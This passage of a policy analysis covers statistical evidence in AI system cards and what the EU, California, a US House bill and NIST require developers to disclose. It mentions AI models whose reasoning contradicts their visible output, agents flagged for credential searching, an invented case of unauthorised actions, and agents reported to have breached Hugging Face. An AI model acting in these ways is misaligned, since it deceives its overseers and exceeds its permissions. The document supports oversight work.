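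The section does not give the number of runs, but another result in it implies a minimum. In the cases where a model carried on and the invented history included reasoning, the institute found that the model's reasoning was at odds with its visible output 68% of the time for Mythos Preview and 15% of the time for Opus 4.7. Allowing for rounding, 68% requires at least 19 cases and 15% requires at least 13. If 13 cases were at most 1.5% of Opus 4.7's runs, there were at least 867 runs. The 19 cases for Mythos Preview imply at least 760. These minimums assume that the percentages are simple shares of runs and that both results come from the same runs.

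If each model had about 870 runs, the counts would be roughly 122 for Mythos 5 and 19 for Mythos Preview. The ratio would be about 6.4, with an interval from 4 to 10 if the runs were independent. The rise is almost certainly real, but how far it applies to other situations is less clear, because the institute says it covered a limited range of scenarios, and hundreds of runs may have come from a few of them.

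### Twenty categories at once

Cards often compare models on many categories, so some differences will look significant by chance. With 20 categories and no real change in any of them, a test at the 5% level produces one significant result on average. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. About half of these false positives will look like improvements, so a developer whose model is no better than the last has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant improvement.

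The behavioural audit in the 5.1 card scores each model on more than 40 measures. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with three earlier models on every measure gives over 120 comparisons, and about six of these would look significant at the 5% level even if the models did not differ. Because the measures come from the same conversations, false alarms would tend to occur together.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, the difference in each category needs a p-value below 0.25% instead of 5%, which makes the confidence intervals about 54% wider. Keeping the same power takes nearly twice as many prompts. The correction is reasonable when a developer picks out its best categories as evidence of progress. But it also makes real declines harder to detect, so a regulator checking for declines may prefer to accept a few false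 alarms.

Retesting the affected categories on new prompts is a better way to check apparent declines. A false alarm has a 2.5% chance of producing another significant decline, while a real decline should reappear if the second test is large enough. OpenAI could retest hateful images, where one small decline among several categories would not be surprising even if Astra were no worse than Sol. It could also retest the rise in flags for credential searching, one of the 11 types of misbehaviour that its Codex monitor tracks. Large overall effects don't need retesting. The fall in Mythos 5.1's harmless rate is more than six standard errors and would remain significant after a correction for thousands of comparisons.

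## What rules require and what a regulator can ask for

Developers who retest a doubtful result or publish the counts behind it usually do so by choice. California's law and the main bill in the US Congress require developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, but neither mentions sample sizes, repeated runs or uncertainty. The European Union's code of practice mentions them only as examples of good testing, and the American guidance that covers them is voluntary.

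### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter commit to evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour". The chapter lists ways to demonstrate this, including "large enough sample sizes", measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under varied conditions. The list is illustrative and sets no minimum for any of them.

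Signatories to the code send the full results to the Commission's AI Office in a confidential report. They have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore follow the code and still publish a system card with no uncertainty intervals.

The confidential report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five transcripts help an official understand what a test involves, but they show little about how often the model fails. If a model fails in 3% of runs, five random transcripts have only a 14% chance of including a failure.

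The code is voluntary but the Act is binding, so a developer that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance another way. The Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine these developers from August 2026. Article 91 also lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess compliance, so an analyst at the AI Office has a firm legal basis for sending a developer detailed questions about a test.

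### California's law and the bill in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and "the results of those assessments".

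The law does not define what counts as a result, so a sentence stating that the model stayed below a threshold may well be enough. That fits the bill's purpose. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans and only requires developers to explain what they do.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create similar duties nationwide. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Democrat Lori Trahan on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Before releasing a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have to publish "each assessment of catastrophic risk" made under its safety framework and "the results of each such assessment".

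The word "each" could help an analyst because it seems to cover tests whose results the developer would rather not disclose. However, the bill defines "assessment" as only a review by a licensed outside verifier, which makes little sense in this passage. Unless Congress corrects the definition, a developer could argue that the duty doesn't cover its own tests.

The bill leaves most technical detail to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could prescribe the format of developers' reports and would have to set minimum requirements for outside assessments. For the largest developers, defined as companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years, the Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The published information would have to be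 machine-readable, which suits event counts and sample sizes. If the bill passed, the Under Secretary could therefore require these statistics without further legislation.

Section 9(b), however, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including disclosure of the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of tests for catastrophic risk. A new state rule requiring sample sizes for such tests would fall within that ban. If the bill passed as introduced and the Under Secretary issued no rule on statistics, any American rule requiring them would be unlikely. The text may change. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that, under a summary Trahan released on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand.

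The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not have to report on it.

### Guidance from NIST and its partners

The US standards institute NIST has drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March 2026 and gives "voluntary adoption" as the aim. The draft focuses on what models can do, though NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. Princeton University's comment on the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urged NIST to widen that scope and treat reliability as a separate objective, since accuracy alone isn't enough.

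A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, deals directly with uncertainty. CAISI, the NIST centre responsible for it, gives one confidence interval for accuracy on a benchmark's own items and another for accuracy on similar items in general. It analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks with *generalized linear mixed models*, a form of regression that can estimate the items' difficulty as well as the AI models' performance. This often gave more precise estimates than the usual methods. An analyst could cite the report when asking a developer which kind of accuracy an interval describes.

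Official guidance covers tests of safety behaviour less fully. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes red-team tests, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. The excluded tests include jailbreaks, prompt injection and simulated office work. The network notes that many of the practices also suit agents, and it refers readers to more specialised documents.

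| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Operative words | Sample sizes, runs or uncertainty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that sign; the AI Act binds the others too | "high scientific and technical rigour" | Yes, as examples | Published July 2025 |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; risk results only if revenue exceeds $500 million | "the results of those assessments" | No | In force |
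| FRONTIER Act | Would bind developers above 10^26 operations | "the results of each such assessment" | No, but the regulator could add them | Bill, not passed |
| NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3 | Nobody | "voluntary adoption" | Yes, most directly in 800-3 | 800-2: draft, comments closed in March; 800-3: published |

### Cutting Kaur's template to eight fields

Since the American rules don't specify the statistics, an analyst has to decide what to request. The reporting template Kaur proposes is a good starting point, but it has 22 fields for each category of harm and each model. A card covering 20 categories would need 440 entries for a single model.

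Many of the fields are unnecessary because an analyst can calculate them from others. The likelihood ratio, for example, follows from the number of trials and the test's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. The developer shouldn't supply the evidential threshold, because it depends on how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay, and the regulator should judge that.

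A laboratory already holds the counts required for the template, but not the data for every field, as Kaur says it does. A developer that hasn't measured a test's success rate against a known unsafe model would need new runs to do so. To complete the template, a developer must also report how far the test prompts are from each kind of real use, including attacks, and Kaur acknowledges elsewhere that no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

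Kaur designed the template for results of zero failures, so it lacks two fields that an analyst needs more generally. One is for the reasoning effort, token budget and safeguards, and the other is for tests that the developer ran but left out. The list below adds both and keeps only the fields that can change a conclusion.

| Field | Question to the developer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
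| Unit | What counted as one event, and what counted as one trial? | Existing records |
| Event count | In how many trials did the event occur? | Existing records |
| Sample size | How many different items and how many trials were there, and which did you exclude? | Existing records |
| Runs per item | How often did each model attempt each item, and what were the results for each item? | Existing records |
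| Interval and method | What is the 95% interval, how did you calculate it, and does it cover only these items or similar ones too? | A calculation from existing records |
| Settings | Which model version, safeguards, tools, temperature, reasoning effort and token budget did you use, and how many attempts made up one score? | Existing records |
| Smallest detectable difference | What was the smallest change that the test had an 80% chance of detecting? | A calculation, ideally made before the test |
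| Tests planned but not reported | Which other tests of this risk did you plan or run, and why did you leave them out? | Existing records, including dated test plans |

If a developer will answer only one question, the analyst should ask for the results for each item. A spreadsheet with one row per item, listing the number of runs and events for each model, is enough to calculate the interval and the smallest detectable difference, and it needn't include the prompts.

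The last field is the hardest to verify, because a developer can write a convincing test plan after seeing the results. Kaur recommends that developers publicly register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. If a developer has not done this, an internal plan with a reliable date is the next best evidence.

New runs are necessary when the developer ran each item only once and the regulator needs to know how consistently the model behaves on it, or when the interval is too wide to support a decision. If a decision rests on zero failures, the analyst should add a ninth question about the test's success rate on a positive control.

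### An invented result before and after the request

Suppose a system card states that a new model takes unauthorised actions half as often as its predecessor, in 3% of runs instead of 6%. The card, the models and all the numbers in this example are invented. The analyst sends the list, and the developer replies:

| Field | Developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Unit | One event is a run with at least one action outside the model's permissions |
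| Event count | 24 for the old model, 12 for the new one |
| Sample size | 40 scenarios and 400 runs per model, with none excluded |
| Runs per item | 10 per model, with results for each scenario attached |
| Interval and method | None calculated |
| Settings | The same for both models, without production safeguards |
| Smallest detectable difference | None calculated |
| Tests planned but not reported | Two: one found a rate of 4% for both models, and a software fault stopped the other |

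With only the counts, the analyst could treat all 400 runs as independent. The 3-point fall would then have an interval from 0.1 to 5.9 points, making it barely statistically significant. The attached results show why that calculation is wrong.

| Scenario | Old model's failures in 10 runs | New model's failures in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 |
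| F | 0 | 1 |
| The other 34 | 0 | 0 |

To allow for the repeats, the analyst makes a paired comparison by scenario. The 40 differences average 3 points with a standard deviation of 12.0 points, so the standard error is 1.9 points. With a multiplier of 2.02 for 40 scenarios, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, which includes zero.

This interval is rough because so many of the differences are zero, but a simpler check gives a consistent result. The new model did better in five scenarios and worse in one. If each of these six differences were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

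The smallest difference the test could detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, or about 5.3 percentage points. Since the old model's failure rate was 6%, the test could reliably detect an improvement only if the new model's rate was about 0.7% or lower.

The analyst can conclude that the new model has probably overcome a serious weakness in scenario B but still fails scenario A most of the time. The results no longer support the original claim that it takes unauthorised actions half as often in general, and the unreported test that found no change is another reason to doubt a general improvement. The narrower conclusion is more useful to a regulator because it identifies a problem that the developer still has to fix. Neither rate predicts how often the product will take unauthorised actions, because the developer switched the production safeguards off.

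If new scenarios varied as much as these 40, the developer would need about 126 of them, with ten runs each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall. About 400 scenarios with one run each would give the same chance, with no more runs per model than the developer has already made.

### Cost

Most items on the list require only records and arithmetic, but developers can object to the cost of repeating long agent tasks. If one run takes a full day and costs $1,000 in computing, 400 runs cost $400,000 for each model. A developer with a fixed budget can spread its runs over more tasks instead of repeating each one.

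The objection is stronger when the tasks take a long time to build. Engineers may need months to build one simulated company network, so building 400 would be infeasible. The developer can then report the wide interval and draw a correspondingly modest conclusion. The regulator should ask for more runs or tasks only if the interval includes both values that would change its decision and values that wouldn't.

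### Security and commercial secrecy

Event counts and sample sizes rarely reveal anything dangerous, but attackers could use a table of failures by type of weapon to find the category where a model is weakest. The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable compromise. Developers could redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted information for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A developer could then publish the overall count and give the breakdown only to officials.

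If a developer refuses to give outsiders access to a model's internal workings, more test runs can sometimes compensate. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model it could inspect. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access.

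However, access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had presented the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The request list has the same weakness, since a regulator using it will catch careless statistics much more readily than invented ones. Both experiments used small classifiers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to frontier models.

Outside checks can be very limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The breach also did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

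### Precise intervals for invalid tests

An interval can make a poor test look scientific. Suppose a model always fails on one type of request, which makes up half of real use but only one in 10,000 of the prompts from which the developer draws its test. A test of 520 prompts would have a 95% chance of finding no failures. If it found none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.57%, even though the rate in real use is at least 50%. The example is extreme, but Kaur shows that a test with no failures places no limit on the real failure rate without some assumption about how the test prompts relate to those in real use.

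This justifies asking what an interval covers, a question the list includes, but it does not justify leaving the interval out. A 0% reported without an interval from the same test would be just as misleading, and readers would not know how many prompts it was based on. The analyst also needs to ask how the test differs from real use, which no statistic in the list measures.

### Judgements that rest on many kinds of evidence

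Developers also base release decisions on interviews with experts, trials with human participants, reports of incidents and the strength of their safeguards. A regulator would be wrong to treat a decision as unsound because one benchmark had a wide interval. Kaur suggests calculating how much each kind of evidence could contribute, but is not confident that this would work for safety arguments that combine numbers with qualitative judgement.

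An analyst can first ask which results would have changed the developer's decision. The analyst can drop requests for statistics on the other benchmarks, because those statistics matter little. But if the developer classified a model as low-risk because it scored below a threshold, the interval around that score is central to the decision.

### Punishing the developers who publish most

If regulators criticise only what they can calculate from published figures, developers will learn to publish less. Outsiders can work out from Anthropic's margins of error that some of its tests were small. OpenAI's test on hateful images may have been even smaller, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI gave no margin of error.

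Regulators can reduce this problem by sending every developer the same list for the same risk, however much each has already published. They can also give developers a reason to disclose sample sizes by assuming, when none is given, the smallest sample that fits the published figure. For example, a safe-response rate of 97% could come from as few as 29 runs, which would give a 95% interval from 83% to 99%. A developer that had made 1,000 runs could narrow that interval to between 96% and 98% by disclosing the number.

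Developers who publish more figures will also publish more mistakes, and they may fear penalties for them. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit inaccurate or misleading statements only when a developer makes them knowingly, and it would exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest miscount that the developer later corrects should therefore not lead to a fine.
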